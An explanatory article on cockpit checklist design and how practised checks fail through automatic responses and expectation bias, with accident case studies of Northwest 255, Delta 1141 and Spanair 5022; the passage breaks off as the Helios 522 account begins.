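# Checklist complacency and challenge-response design in aviation cockpits

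## How cockpit checklists work and why checking becomes automatic

An aircraft checklist is a short written list of settings and conditions that a flight crew goes through at a fixed point in a flight. Airline crews carry two broad kinds. Abnormal and emergency checklists cover problems such as engine fires and failed hydraulics, and crews very rarely need one with passengers aboard. Crews use the normal checklist on every flight to confirm that they have set the aircraft up correctly for the next phase, with separate lists for each phase from starting the engines to shutdown. US rules require every airline to have such a procedure for each aircraft type, and to design it so that nobody in the cockpit has to rely on memory for the items. CASA's *Aircraft checklists* (2024), a circular from the Australian aviation regulator, describes these lists as both setting out the steps of a procedure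 and giving the crew a way to confirm that they completed them. Repetition tends to weaken the second function.

Cockpit checklists are usually traced to 30 October 1935, when Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, crashed at Wright Field in Ohio. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935) reports that the aircraft stalled on takeoff because its elevator and rudder controls were locked. The US Army Air Corps then wrote checklists for its crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) notes that the idea was already decades old and the crash only made it standard practice.

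How often a pilot repeats the checklists depends mostly on the route. In the NASA-funded study *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) found that pilots on short routes may go through them three to ten times a day and ten to thirty times on a typical trip, while pilots on long routes do so once or twice a day. The long-haul pilots they interviewed minded a long checklist less, and over an ocean, with few airports to divert to, it may be the last chance to make sure things are right. Emergency checklists are also used rarely, and everyone who opens one knows that it matters. Degani and Wiener doubted that pilots always consider the normal checklist important.

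### Who reads and who answers

Two pilots share the work, and their roles are separate from their ranks. The flying pilot controls the aircraft's path at a given moment. The monitoring pilot watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. These definitions come from *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Captains and first officers commonly swap roles from one flight to the next, and the monitoring pilot reads most checklists.

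*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a NASA study of airline crews, uses the landing gear as an example. The flying pilot calls for the landing checklist. The monitoring pilot picks up the card or brings up the display and reads out "landing gear". The flying pilot looks at the gear indications, sees that the wheels are down and three green lights are on, one for each locked leg, and answers "down, three green". The monitoring pilot looks at the same indications before reading the next item. After the last item, the monitoring pilot announces that the checklist is complete, and both pilots can turn their attention to something else.

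The spoken part of this exchange, called challenge and response, uses the same words on every flight, and nobody can hear whether a pilot looked. A status response, such as "down, three green," gives the item's actual state, whereas a pilot who answers "set" or "checked" only asserts that the item is correct. A rote response is a correct-sounding answer given from habit or memory, without inspection. A pilot can also give a status response by rote, and on a cockpit voice recording it may sound no different from one based on inspection.

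Airlines vary the pattern. On some lists the monitoring pilot both reads the items and answers them, and a few lists are done silently. In older three-person cockpits, a flight engineer sat behind the pilots and read out a large part of the lists.

### Setting first or reading first

Airlines have two main ways of arranging who does a job such as lowering the landing gear, and when. An "In-range" checklist, which crews ran during the descent at one airline that Dismukes and Berman studied, can illustrate both. The jobs that went with it included turning on the seat belt sign, checking the cabin pressurisation, and scanning the flight instruments for failure flags, the small markers that appear when an instrument is no longer reliable.

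That airline used flow-then-check. When the flying pilot called for the In-range list, the monitoring pilot, working from memory, turned on the seat belt sign, checked the pressurisation and scanned the instruments. A memorised sequence like this, which a pilot performs across the panels before anyone reads a list, is called a flow. The monitoring pilot then picked up the card and checked the seat belt sign and the pressurisation again. The card did not include the instrument scan, which is normal for this format. According to the FAA, the list after a flow holds a subset of the flow's items, chosen because they are the most critical or because they show that the crew did the rest.

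If the airline had written the same list as read-and-do, there would be no flow. The reader would call out "seat belt sign", and the pilot responsible would turn it on and say so before the reader moved on. The crew would then check the pressurisation and scan the flight instruments in the same way. All three jobs would have to be on the card, because nothing else would prompt the crew to do them. Airlines use this format mostly for emergencies, when the crew has no practised flow.

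A crew can miss steps when it uses a checklist meant to verify a completed flow as a list of actions to perform. If the monitoring pilot skips the In-range flow and sets each item while reading the card, the seat belt sign comes on and the pressurisation gets checked, but the instrument scan is missed because it isn't on the card. The crew has still read and answered every line, so it calls the checklist complete. Dismukes and Berman recorded this substitution more often than any other departure from checklist procedure.

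### Two kinds of redundancy

Engineers duplicate a system's parts to protect it against failure, and Degani and Wiener see the same principle in the checklist. They describe two kinds of redundancy. The first, configuration redundancy, comes from checking the aircraft after setting it up, so a pilot who forgets an item in the flow has another chance to find it. In the second, mutual redundancy, one pilot verifies an item and answers while the other looks at it too. Either can lead to trapping, pilots' term for noticing an error and correcting it before it does harm.

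Flow-then-check provides both configuration redundancy and mutual redundancy when the crew does it as written. Read-and-do lacks configuration redundancy because the pilot sets each item and responds to it at the same time, and nobody checks it again. The second pilot can still watch, which preserves mutual redundancy, but airlines have sometimes removed that too. When newer aircraft no longer had a flight engineer, several airlines let the monitoring pilot both challenge and respond alone during certain phases of flight, so those checklists had no mutual redundancy. Some of the airline managers whom Degani and Wiener interviewed thought the paper checklist in two-pilot cockpits performed below the standard they expected.

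If, to use invented figures, a crew gets a particular setting wrong once in a thousand flights and a check misses a wrong setting once in a hundred, the error survives one check once in 100,000 flights. It survives two checks by two people once in ten million. But this calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If the second pilot misses the error for the same reason as the first, the second check adds very little, and the true figure stays close to once in 100,000. If the habit that produced the wrong setting also produces the checklist response, even the first check is less effective than it seems. Most failures of practised checks occur because the errors are not independent.

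### A clash of names

The names for these formats are inconsistent across the literature. Degani and Wiener call flow-then-check "challenge-response". In their usage, the crew makes the settings before the challenge, and they remark that "challenge-verification-response" would be more accurate. They call read-and-do the "do-list".

The FAA uses a different pair of terms in its order to its own inspectors, which is quoted by Albright (2017), a pilot who writes and lectures on flight safety. In the "challenge-do-verify" method, one crew member issues the challenge before anyone has acted, and a second crew member then takes the action and responds. The term sounds like Degani and Wiener's "challenge-response", but the method is much closer to their "do-list". The order's other term, "do-verify", corresponds to flow-then-check, though not exactly. In the order's version, the crew reads the whole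 list again after acting, whereas many airlines now print only a selection of items from the flow.

| Format | What the crew does | Name in Degani and Wiener | Name in the FAA inspectors' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-then-check | Sets everything from memory, then reads a list to verify it | Challenge-response | Do-verify |
| Read-and-do | Reads an item, carries it out, confirms it, moves on | Do-list | Challenge-do-verify |

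This confusion matters because the two sources disagree about which format lets more errors through, and a reader who treats the two "challenge" terms as synonyms will get that disagreement backwards. The plain names are safer because each starts with what the crew does first.

### How a practised check fails

Dismukes and Berman describe how running through a simple checklist becomes fast and fluid after enough repetitions and takes almost no effort. Going back to reading it line by line then feels cumbersome, often when the crew is hurrying to leave. Pilots could hardly work without this fluency, so it is not just sloppiness. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes, in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, explain that in a well-learned flow each step prompts the next, so pilots seldom forget one as long as nothing disturbs the routine. Degani and Wiener add that experience gives the pilot a mental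 model of the task, which speeds up the work and frees attention for other things. However, this model can override what the pilot sees.

Pilots also get almost no feedback on how well they check. The item is nearly always in the right position already, so a pilot who does not look gets the same result as one who does. Dismukes and Berman think that this can slowly erode verification habits without the pilot noticing. Degani and Wiener compare this to seat belt use, where experienced drivers know the danger well but have little in their own experience to remind them of it.

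The simplest failure is automatic speech, in which the pilot answers a challenge without checking the item. Degani and Wiener interviewed fifteen airline pilots and found near agreement that checklists often turned into an automatic routine, which some called "sing-song", with the replies coming from memory. While riding in the cockpit, the researchers also saw that during the busy approach phase the flying pilot would often give the proper answer to a before-landing item immediately, without verifying anything. Some pilots, apparently aware of the weakness, ran through the whole exchange first and then looked round the cockpit to check that their answers were true. This is better than nothing, but it takes spare time after the list and relies on memory, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary. Barshi and Healy (1993), in *Checklist Procedures and the Cost of Automaticity*, regard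 the spoken checklist as a typical example of a procedure that becomes highly routine yet needs close attention. They argue that the routine itself leads to the errors, and they tested this claim in three paper-and-pen laboratory experiments.

A pilot who does look at an item can still misread it because of expectation bias, which means seeing the item in its usual position because it has nearly always been there. Degani and Wiener give the example of the flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed. The flap handle is in the zero slot. The pilot looks at it but sees it in the five-degree slot and calls "flaps 5", because it has been there at this point in the checklist on so many earlier flights. Many of the pilots they interviewed said that something like this had happened to them.

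A flow can produce the same expectation within a couple of minutes. Albright flew the Gulfstream IV business jet for almost a year, using a flow followed by a list. The pilots were proud of how fast they did the flow, and one pilot could finish it in the time Albright took to pick up the checklist. Having just done the flow, they believed deep down that the job was finished, so they hurried the list. Occasionally the pilot in the left seat missed an item in the flow and missed it again when challenged. The pilot in the right seat was then either too busy reading to look, or looked and saw what should have been there instead of what was. Albright openly advocates read-and-do and tells the story to support it, so the story is better evidence that these misses happen than of how often they do.

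Expectation bias weakens mutual redundancy, because two pilots with the same training and similar experience tend to expect the same thing. In an anonymous safety report reprinted by Degani and Wiener, an airliner with a crew of three had the switch open for a valve joining two hydraulic systems when it should have been closed. The second officer, running the pre-start list, answered that it was closed. Before pushback, the captain told the ground crew the same thing and added that one of the hydraulic systems had no pressure, which was also wrong. The pressure reached the nose-wheel steering, and the tow bar broke. The reporter could find only one explanation for the two missed checks: the crew looked at that switch and that gauge before every departure and had come to expect them "closed and zero".

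Looking without seeing is a similar error, and the two often occur together. The pilot looks at the right place, but too briefly or with too little attention to register the actual state. On one flight that Dismukes and Berman describe, the crew reached the checklist item "APU bleed", the supply of compressed air from the small auxiliary engine that serves the aircraft on the ground. The captain answered "On", but it was off. They suggest that the captain may have looked at the switch without taking in its position. Hurry makes this error more likely, and the FAA lists it among the effects of time pressure. Degani and Wiener cite laboratory work in which people who respond faster make more errors, and they expect the same of a pilot who scans a panel in a rush.

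The "may" in that example is justified because an observer in the cockpit can see which way a pilot's head is turned but cannot see attention. From behind, a captain who glanced at the switch without taking it in looks much like one who answered without glancing. Dismukes and Berman call their explanations of what went on in pilots' minds "somewhat speculative, but arguably plausible", which seems about right for all the mechanisms here. Researchers have good evidence that pilots give wrong answers, but less evidence about which lapse lay behind any particular one. The type of lapse matters in practice because a rule that makes pilots turn their heads would deal with the captain who never glanced but do little for the one who did.

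A pilot can also remember an answer that is true of a different flight. In this error, which psychologists call source memory confusion, a person remembers an event correctly but attaches it to the wrong occasion. Nowinski and colleagues found an example in incident reports that US airline crews filed in 2001. Of the 74 reports in which pilots had forgotten to do something they intended to do, 13 involved landing without clearance. Normally the approach controller tells the crew to switch at once to the tower's frequency and call the tower, which then clears them to land. In some of these cases, the controller told the crew to switch later, at a particular point on the approach, and by then they were busy and forgot. Nothing seemed wrong afterward, because on every previous flight they already had their clearance by this stage. Even a pilot who wondered about the clearance could recall receiving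 one many times before. Most of the crews discovered the mistake after landing, when they went to call ground control and found the radio still on the approach frequency.

The same confusion can affect a checklist answer whenever the pilot replies from memory. Sometimes the pilot has to rely on memory because no switch or light shows the answer, such as whether the ground crew has signalled that its equipment is clear of the aircraft. More often the pilot could look, but remembers setting the item in the flow a moment ago and answers from that memory. Dismukes and Berman say written procedures are often vague about whether this is acceptable. The memory may be vivid and accurate but come from the previous flight, a few hours earlier.

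## Northwest 255, Detroit 1987: the checklist that was never started

A crew can also fail to begin a checklist, so that no challenge is ever heard, and then carry on as though they had finished it. On the evening of 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 took off from Detroit for Phoenix with its flaps and slats retracted. Both add lift at low speed; the slats are panels on the front edge of the wing. Fourteen seconds after leaving the ground, the aircraft hit a light pole in a rental-car lot. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, on which the flaps were the first item.

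The pilots were experienced and well regarded. The captain had almost 21,000 flying hours and the first officer had about 8,000. Another first officer knew of the captain's reputation as a "strict, by-the-book pilot", and other captains gave the first officer good reports. The two had already flown 18 flights together that month.

### From the gate to the runway

Northwest's manual required the captain to call for each checklist by name when the aircraft was on the ground, and the first officer to ask about it if the call was late. The first officer also had to announce when each list was complete. On the cockpit voice recording, the crew came close to following this procedure only once, with the before-start list. Even then, the first officer answered three of the captain's items and announced the list complete, and three seconds later the captain said "on, on, on". The first officer read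 the after-start list without anyone calling for it, answered most of it and moved on. The captain did not object, and the NTSB took the ease between them as a sign that both were used to working this way.

Shortly before the aircraft left the gate, the tower reversed the direction of traffic because the wind was shifting. The aircraft began to taxi at about 8:35 pm. The crew's takeoff figures were for the runways in use before the change, but the controller now told them to expect runway 3C, the shortest of the three available. The controller also asked whether they had the latest recorded airport information. The first officer said yes, but the recording only began to play on the first officer's radio about 20 seconds later.

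Northwest's first officers normally extended the flaps out of habit once the aircraft had cleared the parking area, and they did not have to tell the captain. At that stage, Flight 255's first officer was busy copying down the new information and then looking up whether the aircraft was light enough for runway 3C, which it was by about 2,000 pounds. The first officer may also have put off extending the flaps on purpose, since a new runway can require a different setting, but the investigators could not tell.

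The captain was still thinking of the old runway and taxied past the turn onto taxiway Charlie. The first officer had not switched to the new radio frequency, so the controller could not reach them to correct the mistake. Sorting this out took almost two minutes. Just before the confusion began, someone in the cockpit had mentioned the takeoff speeds and the captain had mentioned the trim setting, both items on the taxi checklist. Nobody replied to either remark or mentioned the flaps.

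After that, the crew had time to spare. They chatted about who built a commuter aircraft taking off ahead of them. As their own aircraft moved into position on the runway, the first officer ran through the last items of the short before-takeoff list. They then waited about a minute with the brakes set. According to the flight data recorder, the flap handle stayed in the retracted position from pushback to the crash.

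Two other Northwest pilots, one of them about 150 feet from the runway, watched from their own cockpits and said that the flaps were extended. The NTSB trusted the recorder over the witnesses and cited the fading light. Expectation bias could also explain the mistake, since airline pilots almost never see an airliner take off with its flaps retracted.

### Why nothing prompted the list

The other lists due before takeoff each had an obvious signal to start. Closing the cabin door could prompt the before-start list, starting the last engine prompted the after-start list, and reaching the line where aircraft stop before the runway prompted the before-takeoff list. But a crew could begin the taxi list at any time after the aircraft started moving. Northwest pilots testified that they usually finished it in the first minute or two, while also talking to controllers and finding their way among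 other aircraft.

In practice, the early part of the taxi route served as the prompt for the checklist, and the crew had passed it by the time the first officer finished with the recording and the weight charts. The view outside now matched the part of the taxi where they had always completed the list already, and the NTSB believes both pilots thought they had done so this time too. This is an inference, because neither pilot survived, but it is consistent with how calmly they went on to the next list. The error resembles the source memory confusion that affects single items, except that here the pilots seem to have thought they had completed an entire checklist.

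The taxi and before-takeoff checklists were printed on the same side of a card, and nothing on the card showed whether the crew had read them. Electronic checklists can prompt a crew about an unfinished list, but this aircraft had only the card.

The flap item was well designed. The first officer had to check the handle, the flap indicator and the slat light, then call out the setting. The captain had to look at the indicator and answer with the setting shown there. Both pilots therefore gave a status response, and each backed up the other, but these safeguards didn't help because nobody said "flaps". A challenge protects a crew only if something reliably triggers it. On this flight, the taxi list depended on one pilot remembering to start it while busy with something else.

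The manual relied on a second pilot to remember a checklist if the first forgot it. The NTSB argues that the captain gave up this protection by leaving the first officer to start the checklists. That seems right, but the protection was probably weaker than it appeared, because the captain was passing the same landmarks and was busy looking for taxiway Charlie. If both pilots rely on the same cue to remember a checklist, they are likely to forget it together.

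The flap item had earlier been on a checklist with a more definite cue to start. Until May 1985, crews taxied with the flaps at 15 degrees to shield the engines from debris and then reset them for takeoff, so the item was on the before-takeoff list. When the manufacturer decided that the shielding mattered less than it had thought, Republic Airlines, which Northwest later bought, had crews set the flaps for takeoff at the start of the taxi. It added the item to the taxi list and kept it on both lists during a transition. In December 1986 the airline removed it from the before-takeoff list with the FAA's approval.

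Eight months later, the crew of flight 255 missed the taxi list but read most of the before-takeoff items while moving into position on the runway. If "flaps" had still been among those items, the first officer would very likely have read it out, giving the crew another chance to set them. They might still have missed the error, as the crew of Delta 1141, a Boeing 727, did a year later when they answered the flap challenge and took off with the flaps up. Degani and Wiener record that the NTSB had asked for this kind of late reminder in 1969, after a Pan American Boeing 707 crashed on a takeoff without flaps. It wanted checklists to remind crews, immediately before takeoff, that they had completed every item critical to safety.

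### The warning that stayed silent

The aircraft was also designed to sound a horn and play a recorded voice naming the fault if a pilot pushed the throttles forward for takeoff with the flaps or slats in the wrong position. The cockpit recording from flight 255 contains no such warning. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, would not engage at first because the crew had not set a thrust computer, another item on the missed taxi checklist. The captain noticed the cause, the crew fixed it within seconds, and the takeoff continued.

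Investigators used the stall warning to work out why the takeoff warning had not sounded. The stall warning had two channels, each with its own recording of the word "stall", and the recordings normally overlapped to produce an echo. On flight 255 only one played. The missing channel shared a power supply with the takeoff warning, so that supply had evidently failed. The warning unit survived the crash, passed its tests and had registered no internal fault, and the electrical circuit upstream had been working. By elimination, the NTSB concluded that power had been interrupted at a circuit breaker called P-40, on a panel behind the captain's seat.

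It could not establish why, because the crash had smashed the breaker. It considered three explanations:

- Someone may have opened the breaker deliberately, perhaps to silence a nuisance alarm. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had done so, but could not rule it out.
- The breaker may have tripped without the crew noticing. They had spent about two seconds on the circuit breakers during the before-start list, and the captain, who was badly placed to see that panel, answered "checked".
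- The breaker may have looked closed without conducting. When investigators tested 19 breakers that had fed the same kind of warning unit in Northwest's aircraft of this type, three failed to conduct after several cycles even though they were latched.

The warning system probably still had power about two hours earlier, when a pilot riding in the cockpit heard its recorded voice say "flaps, flaps" after the plane landed at Saginaw.

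The crew had no indication that the warning system had lost power. The cockpit had a failure light for the warning unit, but it came on only for faults inside the unit. In the safety analysis it submitted for certification, the manufacturer wrongly stated that a loss of incoming power would also turn on the light. An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved the system even with the correct statement, because it considered the system non-essential. The engineer explained that pilots had other means of checking the aircraft. The main one was the checklist, so in accepting a weaker warning the FAA had assumed that crews would do the check that this crew missed.

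A warning system without power can also make a crew more confident. The NTSB learned that some Northwest crews advanced a throttle during the taxi to see whether the warning sounded, and took silence to mean that they had set everything correctly. Without power, the warning stays silent however badly the aircraft is configured. Investigators found no sign that flight 255's crew had relied on this test, but they thought the silence during takeoff would have strengthened the pilots' belief that the flaps were down. When the stall warning started, the pilots did not try to extend the flaps. They probably thought they had met windshear, a sudden change in the wind that other crews had been reporting that evening.

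Northwest had required crews to test the takeoff warning system only in certain circumstances, such as when a new crew took over an aircraft. Two weeks after the crash, the manufacturer recommended testing it before every departure from the gate, and all operators of the type adopted the change. That test would catch a system that had already failed at the gate, but not one that lost power during the taxi.

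### Crew discipline or a badly placed list

The NTSB leaned towards poor crew discipline as the explanation. It noted that the crew had taxied past their gate on arrival, left the weather radar on, and missed the frequency change and the turn at Charlie. It judged that they had performed below the standard of an airline crew and that none of the distractions was extraordinary. It recommended that the FAA stress "rigorous adherence" to checklist procedures. But it accepted that the taxi checklist was harder to start reliably than the others, and it suspected that such well-regarded pilots had picked up their loose habits from colleagues. It could not determine how common those habits were at Northwest.

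Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, put more weight on the procedures. They count 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a flight-critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist. They explain that people who are interrupted often form no clear intention to resume the task and may later see nothing that reminds them of it. They consider it unrealistic to expect perfect reliability from pilots who are switching between tasks, and they want airlines to search their procedures for conflicts. One airline overhauled its normal procedures partly because its taxi checklist competed with steering the aircraft, following the route and talking on the radio.

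Dismukes and Berman also describe a flight on which the captain approached the runway without calling for the before-takeoff checklist. The first officer started it anyway, and the captain did not seem surprised. They wonder whether this was normal for some crews. One flight is not enough to tell, but it shows that the habit was not unique to the Northwest crew.

The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. Stricter discipline would still have relied on the two pilots remembering the list, while a better procedure could have tied it to a cue they could not miss while taxiing. The events at Detroit seem to favour changing the procedure, because the crew handled all their checklists loosely but, of the four due before takeoff, missed only the one without a fixed cue.

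### The request for research

The NTSB also wanted to know whether a different kind of checklist would have worked better. At its public hearing in November 1987, Earl Wiener, a University of Miami professor who later co-wrote the NASA-funded checklist study, testified that he knew of no human factors research on how to design one. In the handbooks he had found little more than advice that the type should be visible and the list easy to handle. The NTSB then asked the FAA to bring together researchers from NASA, the industry and pilot groups to find out whether any way of presenting a checklist improved crews' performance. After a commuter aircraft accident, it also asked for standards on checklist typography.

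Degani and Wiener describe a thin response from the FAA. One circular told inspectors to review checklists against the manufacturers' recommendations and existing rules. Another said that smaller commercial operators' checklists should be "clear, concise, and legible", without explaining what that meant. Degani and Wiener searched American and Western European databases and found the same lack of research on the checklists airlines were actually using. They began by studying the printed card as a display, but decided that the core of the problem lay in the ideas behind the lists' design and in the social conditions that led some pilots to misuse the lists or not use them at all.

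## Delta 1141, Spanair 5022 and Helios 522: spoken checks that missed a wrong setting

The crew of Northwest 255 never started the checklist that included the flaps. The crews of Delta 1141, Spanair 5022 and Helios 522 ran checklists that included the incorrectly set item, but took off without correcting it. In the Delta accident at Dallas and the Spanair accident at Madrid, the voice recorders captured a pilot stating the correct flap setting while the flaps were up. No recording of the checks survives from Helios 522, which crashed near Athens, so investigators worked out the error from flight data and the wreckage.

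### Dallas, 1988: "Fifteen, fifteen, green light"

On 31 August 1988, a year after the Detroit crash, Delta Air Lines flight 1141 took off from Dallas-Fort Worth with its flaps and slats retracted. It began to bank just after leaving the ground, hit a landing system antenna and crashed. Twelve of the 101 passengers and two of the seven crew died. The aircraft was a Boeing 727 with a three-person cockpit, and the second officer read the checklist aloud.

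The spoken check failed on Delta 1141. *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXIV*, a commentary on the accident by Aviation Lessons Unlearned, quotes the NTSB's transcript of the cockpit voice recording, in which the second officer calls the flap item and the first officer answers "Fifteen, fifteen, green light". The transcript alone would suggest that the flaps were at 15 degrees, but investigators found the flap handle in the up position. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported the same finding in its coverage of the NTSB's hearing.

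The first officer's answer was good by the usual standards. It was a status response and would have been correct on almost any other flight. CIAIAC's *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011), the Spanish investigators' report on the Madrid crash, cites the Dallas crash as an example of expectation bias because the crew reported both the lever and the indicators as correct.

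The time between a challenge and its reply limits how much a pilot could have inspected after the challenge, but the pilot may also have looked before it. The first officer at Dallas could have answered from habit, or glanced at the gauges and misread them as showing the usual fifteen.

The takeoff warning failed to sound, as it had at Detroit. A switch on the third engine's throttle should have completed the warning's circuit when the pilots pushed the throttles forward, but investigators concluded that it had not closed. They found contamination on its contacts. The crew told them the takeoff run had seemed normal.

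The NTSB attributed the accident to poor cockpit discipline and the failed warning. Its documents indicated that the pilots had broken federal rules and chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes shortly before takeoff (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). The board voted 4 to 1 for its findings, which also faulted Delta for not modifying its procedures, checklists and training, and the FAA for not correcting Delta's deficiencies (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). Degani and Wiener count the crash as the third in 15 months in which the NTSB named checklist misuse among the probable causes.

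Poor discipline explains the chatting better than it explains the first officer's answer about the flaps. The answer was complete and correctly worded, so it would have sounded compliant to anyone listening. A stricter captain might have stopped the conversation, but would have had no reason to question "fifteen" without also looking at the gauges.

### Madrid, 2008: four chances to find the flaps

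Spanair flight 5022 crashed at Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Like Northwest 255, the aircraft was an MD-82 that took off with its flaps and slats retracted. CIAIAC identified four occasions on which the crew should have set the flaps or noticed that they were still up.

The crew had already taxied out once that afternoon, with the flaps correctly extended to 11 degrees. At the runway, after being cleared for takeoff, they reported a problem with an air temperature probe, whose reading had reached 104 °C. The probe's heater, which is supposed to run only in flight, was running on the ground. The crew returned to a parking stand, where the flaps were retracted. A technician found that the rules allowed a flight without the heater if no icing was forecast and suggested cutting its power, and the captain agreed.

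By then the flight was more than an hour late. It was about 30 °C outside, the stand had no external air conditioning, and the captain had remarked on the delay. The first officer worried about whether the autothrottle would work and returned to the subject five times, the last just before takeoff.

After returning to the stand, the crew was formally preparing a new flight, but parts of the cockpit were still set up for the old one. The first officer made the engine start request on the wrong frequency because the radio was still tuned to the one they had last used. The pilots also had a recent memory of taxiing the same aircraft with its flaps at 11 degrees. CIAIAC does not say that they confused the two departures, but the conditions strongly favored source memory confusion.

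The first chance to set the flaps came after engine start, when Spanair crews normally extended them. Most of the airline's pilots told investigators that the captain asked for flaps once the ground staff had signalled the area was clear, and the first officer then moved the lever. The operations manual did not say whether the first officer should wait for that request. A colleague remembered this captain as "the kind of pilot who asked for flaps". This time the captain did not ask, and the first officer did not move the lever. CIAIAC suggests that the first officer's action depended on a familiar sequence, which did not begin on this flight.

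The after-start checklist should have exposed the omission. Flaps and slats were the ninth and last item, and both pilots had to compare the lever with the indicator before answering "set and checked". The first officer read the first eight items. Before the ninth, the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi, and neither pilot went back to the list. Spanair's manual told crews to announce when they completed each checklist, but the checklist card had no line for this.

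The third chance was on the taxi checklist, which ended with a takeoff briefing that was supposed to include the flaps. The voice recording contains no such briefing. The captain may have thought it unnecessary because the crew had done one before the first taxi. An earlier item on the same list called for checking a green light that shows reserve engine power is available. That light stays dark while the slats are retracted, but a pilot would have had to know this to realize that a dark light could mean the slats were not set.

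As the aircraft turned onto the runway, the first officer read out the final items of the last checklist as "eight, eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed". The "eight" was the centre of gravity position. The first "eleven" was the planned flap setting, which the crew enters on a small wheel between the seats so that the aircraft can calculate its takeoff trim. The second "eleven" should have come from the flap indicator and the lever, which would have shown that the flaps were up.

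CIAIAC considered whether the indicator could have displayed 11 degrees. It has two displays, each driven by a sensor on a different wing, so both sensors would have had to fail and produce the same wrong number. The investigators thought this highly unlikely, and the flight data recorder also showed the flaps at zero throughout the taxi. They concluded that the first officer had not actually checked the instruments.

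The repeated number suggests a weakness in status responses. The first officer had helped prepare this takeoff, knew the flaps should be at eleven and had said "eleven" a moment earlier. A pilot who already knows the right value can state it without looking, so the response may reflect the planned setting rather than the actual one.

The final items did not require a spoken answer. According to the company's pilots, the first officer recited them from memory while the captain silently checked them against the instruments. But the captain was lining the aircraft up with the runway, which meant looking outside, and so could not do the check when the procedure called for it. The pilots' cross-checking had already weakened during the before-start list, when the captain gave four answers before the first officer had read the items.

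### What the Madrid crew already knew

The Spanair pilots do not seem to have had a reputation for carelessness. Colleagues described the captain as disciplined, precise and meticulous, and outside evaluations rated the airline's compliance with procedures as high. The problem was also familiar at Spanair. Its teamwork training covered expectation bias by name. On 1 August, less than three weeks before the crash, its safety department sent a notice asking for stricter attention to checklists while the company was in difficulty and about to cut staff.

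CIAIAC was sceptical of this sort of training and cited expert opinion that airlines often treat it as a formality. Better teaching might well have helped, but a pilot affected by expectation bias feels no doubt about what the gauge shows, so knowing about the bias gives that pilot no particular reason to recheck any one item.

The investigators also found that the training did not clarify who should do what. The full version of the after-start list divided the flap item between both pilots, while the short version used in the cockpit assigned it to the right-seat pilot alone. Pilots at the airline gave different accounts of how the flaps were supposed to be set and checked.

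### The silent warning at Madrid

The MD-82's takeoff warning should have sounded as the throttles went forward, but it is not on the recording. CIAIAC never established why. It mainly suspected a relay called R2-5, a switch that signals to several systems whether the aircraft is on the ground. The relay serves both the takeoff warning and the temperature probe's heater, so if it wrongly signalled that the aircraft was in the air, the heater would come on and the warning would stay off.

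A ground test on a similar aircraft in Washington reproduced both faults. When the relay's power was simulated as disconnected, the probe heated up, the warning did not sound, and the participants noticed nothing else wrong. The evidence from the Madrid aircraft was less clear. Laboratory examination showed that the relay's heater contacts had fused together at some point. That would explain the hot probe but not the silent warning, because in tests a relay with stuck heater contacts still operated the warning's contacts normally. Other recorded data, including the engines' idle speeds, indicated that the relay had power.

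If the relay did cause both faults, a single part both sent the aircraft back to the stand, interrupting the crew's routine, and disabled the system meant to catch their mistake. The test results are evidence against this but do not rule it out. Either way, neither the crew nor the technicians had any indication that an overheated probe might mean the takeoff warning was not working.

A test before departure might have revealed the fault. After Detroit, the manufacturer had advised airlines to test the warning before every flight. US airlines generally followed this advice, but some European airlines did not. SAS, the Scandinavian airline that had helped found Spanair and supplied its original checklists, received the recommendation but did not add the test. Spanair required the test only before the first flight of the day, which on 20 August was the morning departure from Barcelona. In October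 2008, the European regulator made the test mandatory before every flight for this family of aircraft.

### How a false answer lasts into the air

Flight 5022 was airborne for about ten seconds and rose no higher than 40 feet. The stall warning sounded as soon as it left the ground. The first officer said "engine failure" in a questioning tone, and the captain asked loudly how to turn off the warning voice. CIAIAC believes that the lack of a takeoff warning had convinced the crew that their flaps were at 11 degrees, so they had few explanations other than engine failure for why the aircraft would not climb.

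The right action could have been as simple as extending the flaps. In May 2005, a Boeing 737-800 took off from Washington's Reagan National Airport without takeoff flaps, and a tripped circuit breaker had silenced its warning. At about 100 feet, the control column began to shake, a sign of an approaching stall. The first officer noticed the wrong flap setting and extended the flaps, and the crew regained control.

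After the Delta 1141 crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that airlines included a flap check in their stall recovery procedures, and the FAA told its inspectors to do so. But in 2008, neither Boeing's nor Spanair's stall recovery procedure for the MD-80 family, which includes the MD-82, had a step for checking the flap lever. CIAIAC suspects that Boeing left it out because it assumed that crews know how their aircraft is configured. That assumption depends on the takeoff checks, so a false answer during those checks also weakens the procedure the crew would need to recover from the resulting stall.

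The accidents give a skewed picture of how often takeoff warnings work, because investigators see the flights on which both the crew's checks and the warning failed. A crew that hears the warning usually stops on the runway and writes a report. CIAIAC searched NASA's collection of voluntary safety reports and found 51 cases involving these warnings, of which 27 were attempted takeoffs in the wrong configuration. In every case on a Boeing 737, something had interrupted the crew's normal procedures.

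### Larnaca, 2005: one word for eight actions

Helios Airways flight 522 left Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens and Prague on 14 August 2005. All 121 people aboard the Boeing 737-300 died when it ran out of fuel after almost three hours and crashed north-west of Athens airport. The fault was a selector left in its manual position. The Greek accident investigation board (AAIASB) traced the setting to maintenance the night before in its *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006).

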